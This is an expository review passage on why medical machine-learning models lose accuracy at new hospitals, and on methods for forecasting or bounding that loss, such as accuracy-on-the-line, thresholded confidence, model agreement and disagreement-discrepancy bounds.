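A model trained at one hospital often does worse at another. Dwork and colleagues say this is well known among medical researchers and call it the Harvard-Stanford problem. It arises when two hospitals each train a model and each model has a higher error at the other hospital than at home. No patient is harmed as long as each hospital uses its own model, but a rural clinic without enough data to train one has to use someone else's.

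A model may be less accurate at a new hospital because it fails to transfer or because the patients there are harder to diagnose. If a model trained at Harvard has an error of 8% at Harvard and 20% at Stanford, we can't tell which from those two scores alone. We also need the error at Stanford of a model trained there. If it is 18%, a better transfer method could gain little, but if it is 8%, most of the loss comes from the transfer. The benchmarks make the same comparison when they include a model trained on the test domain.

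Dwork and colleagues list two groups of causes for the differences between hospitals' data. The first group is technical, such as how hospitals collect specimens and which batches of chemicals they use. These factors change the measurement process, so the same patient would produce different data at each hospital. The second group is differences between the hospitals' populations, for example in diet, genes and exposure to pollutants. If these change only how common each kind of patient is, the new hospital's patients are a reweighted mix of familiar cases, and the guarantees for mixtures apply.

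Researchers can test whether a new mix of patients fully explains a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 80% of early-stage patients and 95% of late-stage patients at its home hospital, where 20% of patients are early-stage, so its overall accuracy is 92%. At a new hospital where 60% are early-stage, the change in mix alone would lower its accuracy to 86%. If the observed accuracy is 75%, the mix explains 6 of the 17 lost points. The other 11 must come from differences within the groups, such as a new scanner, new grading rules, or kinds of patient that the two stages do not capture. Scanning the same patients on both hospitals' machines would isolate the effect of the scanner.

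Dwork and colleagues do not estimate how much of the loss each group of causes explains. The closest evidence in the benchmarks points towards changed measurements. In the motor dataset, the faults are the same under all four operating conditions, but the vibration and sound differ. ERM was right only 42% of the time on one of the conditions after training on the other three, while a model trained on that condition was right 99.8% of the time. A model that does well on each training condition could not fall to 42% on any mixture of them. This is only an analogy for hospitals, and it is probably closer for scans and tissue slides than for a table of ages and diagnoses.

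Whether adding hospitals to the training set helps depends on what they contribute. As a rough comparison, on the data on actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, a method called SimMMDG averaged 63.6% on a new domain after training on one of the others and 69.4% after training on both. Training on both also means more data, so part of the gain may not come from variety. A fair test with hospitals would keep the total number of scans fixed.

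Adding a hospital to the training data can also do harm if its proportion of ill patients differs from that of the others. The finding in the label-shift example is four times as common on the scans of ill patients as on those of healthy ones. At hospital A, half of the patients are ill, and a model trained there correctly gives a patient with the finding a 0.80 probability of illness. At hospital B, only 5% are ill, so the correct probability is 0.17. B's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images, and a model trained on both hospitals can lower its average loss by learning to associate the mark with a lower probability of illness. A third hospital has the same scanner as B, but half of its patients are ill. There, the model trained on both hospitals gives patients with the finding a probability of 0.17, when the correct probability is 0.80. A model trained only on A would have been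 right, provided that the mark did not disturb its predictions.

### ERM's record and its optimality theorem

ERM performs well in DomainBed, and a theorem shows that its regret grows at the optimal rate when an adversary mixes known domains. Dwork and colleagues cite both kinds of evidence for ERM's strength, but describe the theory as applying to specific formal settings. Those settings have little in common with the benchmarks, so the DomainBed results do little to confirm the theorem.

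The theorem assumes strongly convex losses, so its guarantee fails for the models in DomainBed, which are all neural networks. It also assumes that each new domain is a reweighted mixture of the old ones. No mixture of photographs, cartoons and paintings contains sketches, so the game does not allow the adversary to choose sketches as the test domain, as PACS does. Finally, regret is a total over a long sequence of domains, while a benchmark measures accuracy on one new domain after training on a few.

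The theorem also could not have been used to predict what raised the scores. It compares strategies for choosing parameters within a fixed class of models and does not cover pretraining, yet switching to a different pretrained network changed ERM's accuracy on PACS by more than ten points. MOOSA's 8.3-point lead on motor faults does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only the worst-case rate.

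The near-tie in DomainBed has more ordinary explanations. Most of the methods can behave like ERM, all of them started from the same pretrained network, and three or so training domains give little evidence about which features will remain reliable in a new one.

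## Predicting accuracy before any data from the new domain exist

A hospital considering a model trained elsewhere will want to know how accurate the model will be on its own patients. If the hospital has no scans to share yet, the developers have to estimate this from the training domains alone. They can use the model's accuracy on data similar to its training data, on test examples unlike any in the training data, or on a training domain they held out. Each estimate depends on an assumption about the new hospital that they cannot confirm from the training data.

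### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different distribution. For many pairs of distributions, a plot of one accuracy against the other is almost a straight line when both axes use the *probit* scale.

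This scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Near 100%, small gains in accuracy therefore count for more. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b.$$

The table shows some of the fits. An R² of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the line.

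| Training data and new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, and a new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, and ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, and a new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, and images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, and new camera traps (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
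| Camera traps, and new camera traps (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more examples moved it along the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data. Models usually did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Bounds based on the distance between two domains cannot explain this, because they predict accuracy precisely only when the two accuracies have to be nearly equal.

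Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. Two equally common classes have inputs scattered around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new domain, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, the second moves to the opposite point, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

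$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed θ, so the last term is of order 1/√d. Dropping it leaves a line with slope α/γ. For example, if α = 0.7 and γ = 1, models that are 80%, 95% and 99% accurate on familiar data are about 72%, 87% and 95% accurate on the new data.

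The slope depends on α and γ, which describe the new domain, so a user who has data only from the training domains can use the line to rank models but can't tell how accurate the best one will be in the new domain. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a linear trend on shifts similar to one where a trend has already appeared. A developer might then reuse the slope measured at one new hospital for the next, if both differ from the training hospitals in the same way.

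Another, more intuitive explanation is that the new domain contains the same kinds of example but more hard ones. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) finds that this change is a major source of the accuracy drop on new datasets. Suppose one model is right on 98% of easy examples and 60% of hard ones, and a better model is right on 99% and 70%. If 10% of examples are hard, they score 94.2% and 96.1%. If half are hard, they score 79.0% and 84.5%, and the better model scores higher whatever the mix.

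Using the line as a forecast thus assumes interpolation in the sense of mixtures, and that better models are better on every kind of example. The forecast fails when a shortcut that helped on the training data leads to wrong predictions in the new domain. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the colour model is more accurate than the shape model in the training domains but less accurate in the test domain. The theoretical model excludes this case by assuming that the direction of the shift, Δ, is unrelated to the features that the classifiers use.

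### Where the line bends or slopes down

Miller and colleagues found no linear trend on Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. The linear fit was also poor when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44). As their theory predicts, R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images.

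Teney, Lin and colleagues showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17 can fall as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, with different random seeds and for between 1 and 10 passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they added a penalty that pushed the retrained layers to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, including one where a language model sorts research abstracts from a later period by subject.

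Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how those studies chose their models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared and a vertical line remained. Many benchmarks also keep only the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data, which discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

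Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the slope of the line. A plausible reason is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the right one. This improves its fit to the training data but makes it more likely to make errors when those features change.

Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line, and larger ones give a vertical or falling line. Under the largest shifts, no model does well. One example is training on infographics and testing on quickdraw doodles, a style on which CLIP also failed in the removal experiments. The researchers call the ordering informal and warn that nobody can know in advance where a new task falls on it.

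### Does a clean line make a benchmark a poor test?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if models that exploit every correlation in the training data also do best on the new domain, the benchmark contains no shortcut that is harmful there, so it can't test whether a model avoids such shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and prove that the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the condition in words: non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

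Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images of ill patients showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar data but misses patients who have not yet been treated. Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and most showed a clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original domain and accuracy on the new one. One example is the satellite image dataset. According to *Spawrious* (2023), its labels differ between African and other regions, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse that correlation.

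The theorem implies that the conditions fail when there is a clean line, but not that they hold when the line is missing, since random noise on images can also break it. Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. A benchmark in which shortcuts keep working may be a realistic test for someone who wants to classify next year's satellite images.

Success on one benchmark with harmful shortcuts may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods by their accuracy on the group where each did worst. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, another image dataset.

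A strong linear correlation between models' accuracy on the familiar domain and on a new one can also hide failures within one benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched each test domain for a large subset of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the familiar domain do worse. They searched with one group of models and checked the result on others. In chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test domain but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was 41% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, but only 6% of the sketches in PACS. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets.

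These subsets show that the line is an average over examples that behave differently, but they do not show how much accuracy is at stake. A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the trend, and the accuracy lost could be small. Wrong labels could also contribute to the negative correlation, because a better model more often gives the right answer where the recorded one is wrong. The researchers argue against this because the most misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which makes label noise less likely to be the main cause but does not rule it out. The subsets are also hard to describe in advance. One category of pleural disease had a prevalence of 68% in the X-ray subset and 61% overall, a difference too small for a hospital to use as a warning about its own patients.

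This study reports a positive correlation on Camelyon17 across the whole test domain, whereas Miller and colleagues found no trend and Teney and colleagues found a negative correlation. The sign of the correlation evidently depends on which models and hospitals a study includes. A developer with a few models of one type therefore has little reason to trust the line to predict accuracy at a new hospital.

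### Splitting tests by resemblance to the training data

Another approach is to test a model on examples that resemble nothing in its training data. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, applied this approach to search systems, which rank passages by relevance to a query. They classed a test query as interpolation if the training data contained a similar query, and as extrapolation otherwise. Standard benchmarks mostly measure interpolation. For example, 79% of the queries in one test set from 2019 had the same or a similar intent as some training query.

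Zhan and colleagues kept the test queries fixed and built two kinds of training set, one containing the training queries whose embeddings were closest to those of the test queries, and one excluding them. They trained 24 models on sets of each kind, combining eight training methods with three sizes. They then tested all 48 models on 14 datasets from other fields, without further training, to see whether the models' ranking on the original test queries predicted their ranking on each new dataset.

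For TREC-Covid, a biomedical collection, the rank correlation was 0.84 for the extrapolation models and 0.54 for the interpolation models. On nine of the 14 datasets, the extrapolation correlation was clearly higher, at 0.72 to 0.94, compared with 0.54 to 0.79 for interpolation. Each correlation compares models within one group of 24, so the test does not show that the same models' extrapolation scores predict better than their interpolation scores. With so few models, the gap on any single dataset is also uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the agreement across nine.

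The split can change whether one system looks clearly better than another. With 45,000 training queries, a standard dense retrieval model, which represents the query and the passage separately, scored 0.647 under interpolation, and ColBERT, which compares their individual words, scored 0.649. Under extrapolation, the dense model scored 0.558 and ColBERT scored 0.633.

The forecast failed on the other five datasets, where the extrapolation correlation was at most 0.50 and in three cases negative. Four of these datasets define relevance differently. In one, the right answer to an argument is a counterargument. Zhan and colleagues suspect that these different definitions explain the failures. That would fit the method, which treats extrapolation as distance from the training inputs, as the coverage definition does. It can therefore detect unfamiliar questions but not a change in the right answer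 to a familiar one.

Later results on images point to the same weakness. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected the test images farthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data often still did better on these images, so selecting by distance did not reveal the failures that the researchers' search had found. Coverage worked better for materials, where it separated accurate predictions from poor ones. One likely reason is that the same physics determines every label for materials, whereas a shortcut learned from images can fail on an image that looks ordinary.

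### Holding out a training domain as a rehearsal

With E training hospitals, leave-one-domain-out validation gives the average error

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(f_{-e}),$$

where $f_{-e}$ is the model trained without hospital e. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used such averages to choose settings, but the same number can serve as a forecast. If all the hospitals, including the new one, are independent draws from one population, it is an unbiased estimate of the average error at a new hospital for a model trained on E − 1 hospitals. The final model trains on all E, so it may do slightly better. If the developer also picked the settings with the lowest average, however, the forecast is too optimistic, and only an additional hospital that played no part in the choice can correct it.

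Even a valid average error is a poor guide to the error at one particular hospital. Suppose the errors at five held-out hospitals are 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.25, with an average of 0.14. If a new hospital comes from the same population, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest error, so the new one has roughly a one in six chance of an error above 0.25. It takes 19 training hospitals to reduce the chance that a new one exceeds the highest observed error to 5%.

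Holding out each training domain in turn gives a misleading estimate when all of them share a correlation that the new domain lacks. In Coloured MNIST, this method predicts 85% accuracy for a model that relies on colour, but the model's accuracy is 10% in the test domain, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to these three. When colour was related to the label in the same way as in the two training domains, the methods tested still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. This gap was much smaller when the correlation was reversed in the added domain too. A useful estimate therefore needs at least one training domain in which the correlation fails.

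The same failure can occur with medical data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to clinical data and reversed it in the test domain. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Domain generalisation methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

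Pretraining can also make the held-out test domain too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, which may carry information about the test domain. If they do, as when CLIP is tested on sketches, accuracy on that domain is likely to overestimate accuracy on a domain that the pretraining data lack, such as a new scanner whose images appear nowhere on the web.

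Holding out domains thus treats the new domain as another random draw and captures only the kinds of difference that already occur among the training domains. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead requires the user to state, in a causal diagram, which parts of the data-generating process may change. If only the link between label and colour may change in Coloured MNIST, the error of a model that uses shape stays at 0.25, while the error of one that uses colour could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Users sometimes have this kind of knowledge, which cannot be learned from the training domains. For example, a doctor knows that chest tubes are inserted after the diagnosis, and can therefore predict that a model that relies on them will fail on untreated patients.

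## Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data of the new domain

A new hospital can often share scans long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. Developers can then estimate the model's accuracy there by running it on these scans and comparing its outputs with those for the training hospitals. This estimate takes account of how the new scans differ, which a forecast based only on the training hospitals can't do. But developers can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the same scan still indicates the same diagnosis.

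### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose half of all scans show a certain finding, and the model diagnoses illness only in patients who have it. At hospital X, all patients with the finding are ill and all others are healthy, so the model is always right. At hospital Y, the scans look the same, but half of the patients with the finding are healthy, as are all patients without it, so the model's error is 25%. Any method that uses only the model, its training data and the new scans must give the same estimate for both hospitals.

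Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can determine the accuracy of every possible classifier in a new domain only if our assumptions leave only one possible p(y|x) there. This holds even with unlimited labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled test data. If we knew p(y|x), we could also work out the best classifier for the new domain, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as learning the task there.

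Covariate shift (within the training support) and label shift are each strong enough assumptions to predict accuracy from unlabelled data, but they can give different predictions for the same data. In the earlier label-shift example, 10% of patients are ill, and a model that diagnoses illness from the finding is wrong for 20% of both the ill and the healthy. At a new hospital, half of the scans show the finding, which is consistent with either assumption. If p(y|x) has stayed the same, the error there is 36%. If p(x|y) has stayed the same, half of the patients are ill and the error is still 20%.

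### Confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label, and its *confidence* is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new domain's data. This estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to correct the confidence on held-out data from the training domain, but this correction may not suit the new domain.

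Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out labelled data from the training domain, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 10% of these examples fall below.
3. Count how many unlabelled examples from the new domain fall below the same threshold. If 27% do, the estimated error is 27%.

The model gets some examples below the threshold right and some above it wrong. The estimate is correct when these two groups are equally large. Step 2 guarantees this in the training domain but not in the new one.

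Garg and colleagues prove that the groups stay balanced in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, provided that the classifier relies at least partly on the reliable feature and only the strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label changes. The colour model in Coloured MNIST does not use the reliable feature. Its confidence is about 85% on every image in both the training and test domains, so no method based on its confidence can detect that its accuracy has fallen to 10%.

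ATC predicted accuracy well on ordinary benchmarks. With temperature scaling, and with entropy instead of the highest probability as the measure of confidence, its estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet's test set and 2.7 on satellite images. It did much worse on BREEDS, four datasets that group ImageNet's categories into broader classes. When the test images came from subcategories absent from the training data, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. Every other method in the comparison did worse on these shifts.

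### Agreement between models

Comparing two models' predictions requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on familiar data and on new data. When the networks' accuracies on the two datasets lie on a line, their rates of agreement do too, and the two lines are nearly the same. For satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

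Agreement rates between models supply the slope and intercept that a user cannot get from training-domain data alone. The user fits a line to these rates on the probit scale, then applies it to a model's accuracy on familiar data to predict its accuracy on the new data. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, for example, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data should have about 87% on the new data. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others.

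| Average error of the estimate, in percentage points | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tissue images, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| New camera traps | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Users can see this from unlabelled data, which is an advantage over ATC, whose estimate comes with no such warning. The method requires several networks, but snapshots of one network taken during training may be enough. With snapshots, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on a new ImageNet one.

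Baek and colleagues have no proof that the two lines must coincide, and the lines did not coincide for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The method also fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut. Networks that classify digits only by colour agree on every image in every domain, so their agreement stays perfect even when their accuracy collapses.

### Distance and density

If errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, a developer could use that distance to predict accuracy. Doing so requires labelled examples from other domains to relate the two, and the relationship may not hold in the new domain. Garg and colleagues tested this on one BREEDS dataset, using the drop in average confidence as the distance. They fitted a line on shifts that kept the same subcategories and applied it to shifts with new ones. The predicted accuracies were off by 13.3 points on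 average, compared with 24.4 without the fitted line and 10.2 for average thresholded confidence (ATC), which required no labelled data from shifted domains.

Another problem with distances based on telling two domains apart is that a faint mark from a new scanner is enough to give them their largest value, even if the mark has no effect on the diagnoses. *Suitability Filter* (2025) therefore treats detecting a shift and estimating its effect on accuracy as separate tasks.

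Densities are more useful under covariate shift. *Importance weighting* recomputes the error after reweighting the labelled examples to match the new inputs, as in the earlier calculation for a hospital with more early-stage patients. It is exact if p(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are right, but it can't account for kinds of patient missing from the labelled data. A version that weights examples by the model's confidence was wrong by 22 to 32 points on the new BREEDS subcategories. For materials, low coverage identified individual predictions that were unreliable, but it didn't provide an estimate of accuracy.

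### A bound from a rival model

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on the training domain S and disagree with it on the new domain T. The *disagreement discrepancy* between the model h and a critic h′ is

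$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr_T[h\ne h'] - \Pr_S[h\ne h'].$$

If the critic were the true labelling rule, this would be exactly the increase in the model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than that of the critic they find. They argue that nature does not choose labels to make a particular model fail, whereas the critic's training does. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

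$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h) + \widehat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of examples from the two domains and the hats mark estimates from samples. Suppose the model's error on familiar scans is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar scans and 30% of new ones. The limit is then 10 + 28 = 38%, plus about 5 points for sampling error with 5,000 scans from each domain and δ = 0.01. With only 68 new scans, as in some of their tests, the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

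The critic is a linear classifier that takes as input either the network's internal features or its raw outputs. Using the features gives it more freedom to disagree, so the bound is safer but looser. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) repeated the experiments, mostly on image datasets, and added their own version, which discourages the critic from disagreeing on new examples that look like training examples. In the table, an estimate "holds" if the true error does not exceed it. *COT* is an estimator that compares the predicted probabilities on the new data with the label frequencies in the training domain.

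| Method | Average error, in points | Held | Held with domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 3% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 20% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% | 18% |
| Discrepancy bound, raw outputs | 15.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Discrepancy bound, features | 28.4 | 100% | 100% |
| ODD, raw outputs | 11.9 | 93% | 73% |

ATC and COT are closer on average, but they usually overestimate accuracy. If their errors were equally likely in either direction, the model's true error rate would be no higher than they estimate about half the time. The discrepancy bound is far more cautious, but its upper limit on the error rate is 28 points too high on average, which may lead a hospital to reject a good model.

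*Domain-adversarial training*, the last column, trains a network to produce features that look alike in both domains. The critic then has few differences between the domains to use, so the bound can be too low even if the model makes many errors. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption.

They also assume that an input has the same correct label in both domains. This assumption fails in Coloured MNIST, where the colour model's average error is 15% in the training domains. Digits whose colour indicates the wrong shape class make up 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so no critic can achieve a discrepancy above 37.5 points. Adding this to the training error gives a limit of 52.5% before the sampling term, but the true error is 90%. At hospital Y, where the inputs do not change, the discrepancy would be zero.

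Another weakness is that the critic's training uses a smooth substitute for disagreement, because it can't maximise disagreement directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, even a perfect solution to Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute problem may not have the largest discrepancy. The bound may then be too low. The paper's replacement matched or beat the original in almost 80% of 130 tests. But for small values of δ, the bounds from both versions failed more often than δ allows, so the stated 99% confidence is doubtful.

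Critics can also test for a harmful shift from very few examples. The test trains a critic to predict the correct labels on training data while disagreeing with the model on new patients, and raises an alarm if the critic disagrees more than it could on familiar patients. Marchant and colleagues compared groups of shifted and unshifted patients, using heart-disease data with five levels of severity. With 10 patients per group, their version of the test gave the shifted group the higher score 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the earlier version. With 50 patients per group, both were above 99%.

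### Recent comparisons

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which combines the model's predictions with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then estimates accuracy from how well the model's own predictions fit the combination. Over ten benchmark datasets its average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a thresholded version of COT. FRAP was best on only 6 of 18 test cases, and replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised its error to 7.3. Its advantage is therefore small, and it depends on an outside model that works well in the new domain, as CLIP might for photographs of dogs but not for tissue slides.

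The ranking of methods also depends on the type of shift. *ALSA* (2025) tests two versions of a method that estimates accuracy from the position of a model's raw outputs relative to learned reference points. On one new CIFAR-10 test set, the better version's estimate was off by 0.6 points and ATC's by 4.6. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the better version was off by 4.2 points and ATC by 2.3. A user without labels can't tell which case a new domain resembles.

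For medical use, accuracy may be the wrong quantity to estimate. If 2% of patients have a tumour and a model misses half of them but makes no other errors, its accuracy is 99%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that networks trained on such unbalanced data are often overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Applying the same correction to both classes can make the estimates for each one worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately, so it can estimate the share of tumours the model finds. They tested it in 6,572 settings, including medical images, and report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They focus on changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, rather than changes in what an image means.

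Researchers have also tested some of these methods on language models. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify text. ATC's error in predicting accuracy was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 on online comments, where it was still the best method. Disagreement between two chatbots is harder to define than disagreement between these classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, because a chatbot can express the same answer in many ways. Mishra and Liu leave large language models to future work.

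### Learners that may refuse

Instead of estimating the error, one can let the learner decline to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and the whole unlabelled test set, which an adversary may have chosen. The algorithm returns a *selective classifier*, which answers on some inputs and abstains on others. If some function in a class of bounded VC dimension gives the correct labels in both sets, the classifier answers wrongly on only a small share of the test examples and abstains on only a small share of new examples from the training distribution.

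*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a learner facing arbitrary test examples must be able to abstain and have access to the test set. Suppose a disease occurs only when some blood level lies within an unknown narrow range, and none of 1,000 training patients falls inside it. The range could lie in any gap between their levels, and every patient at a new hospital might fall within it. A learner that chose where to abstain before receiving the new patients' levels would have to abstain on nearly all levels or risk being wrong about every new patient. If the new patients all fall in one gap, a learner with access to their levels can abstain only there.

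The guarantee does not limit how often the classifier abstains in the new domain, so a classifier that abstains on every scan from a new hospital could still satisfy the theorem. The algorithm is oracle-efficient, meaning it is fast whenever empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is fast, but theory does not guarantee that ERM is fast for neural networks.

*Testable learning with distribution shift*, which *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced, accepts or rejects the new domain as a whole. The learner examines labelled training data and unlabelled test data, then either rejects or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its test error. It may reject only if it detects a shift, so it can't protect itself by rejecting everything. The guarantee depends on

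$$\lambda = \min_{f\in\mathcal C}\,\big[\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big],$$

the lowest total error that one model in the class $\mathcal C$ can achieve on the two domains. If the training hospital is like X and the new one is Y, λ is 0.25. The inputs are identical, so the learner has no grounds to reject, and its certificate allows an error of at least 25%. The user can't see this, because computing λ requires labels from Y.

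The efficient algorithms in the 2023 work cover simple model classes, such as linear classifiers, and require the training inputs to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, so they don't certify a deep network trained on scans. λ is also a loose benchmark when the two domains are the same. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time in both, λ is 10%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different benchmark that gives sharper guarantees and includes ordinary learning with imperfect models as a special case.

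### When a check passes or fails

If the new scans pass such a check, the developers may conclude that it found no input change that would make the model fail, provided that the same scan still indicates the same diagnosis. That condition is a medical question and can't be tested with any of these estimators. An ATC estimate of 10% error is also weaker evidence than a discrepancy bound of 10%, because ATC usually underestimates the error.

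A failed check shows that the scans differ or that the method can't rule out a high error. The model may still be accurate, for example if the only difference is a harmless scanner mark. The sensible response is to get labels for a random sample of the new patients first, because labelling only the suspicious cases would not give the overall error. At hospital Y, the model passes every unlabelled check but is wrong a quarter of the time. Checking it against confirmed diagnoses for 20 randomly chosen patients would have a 99.7% chance of revealing at least one error.
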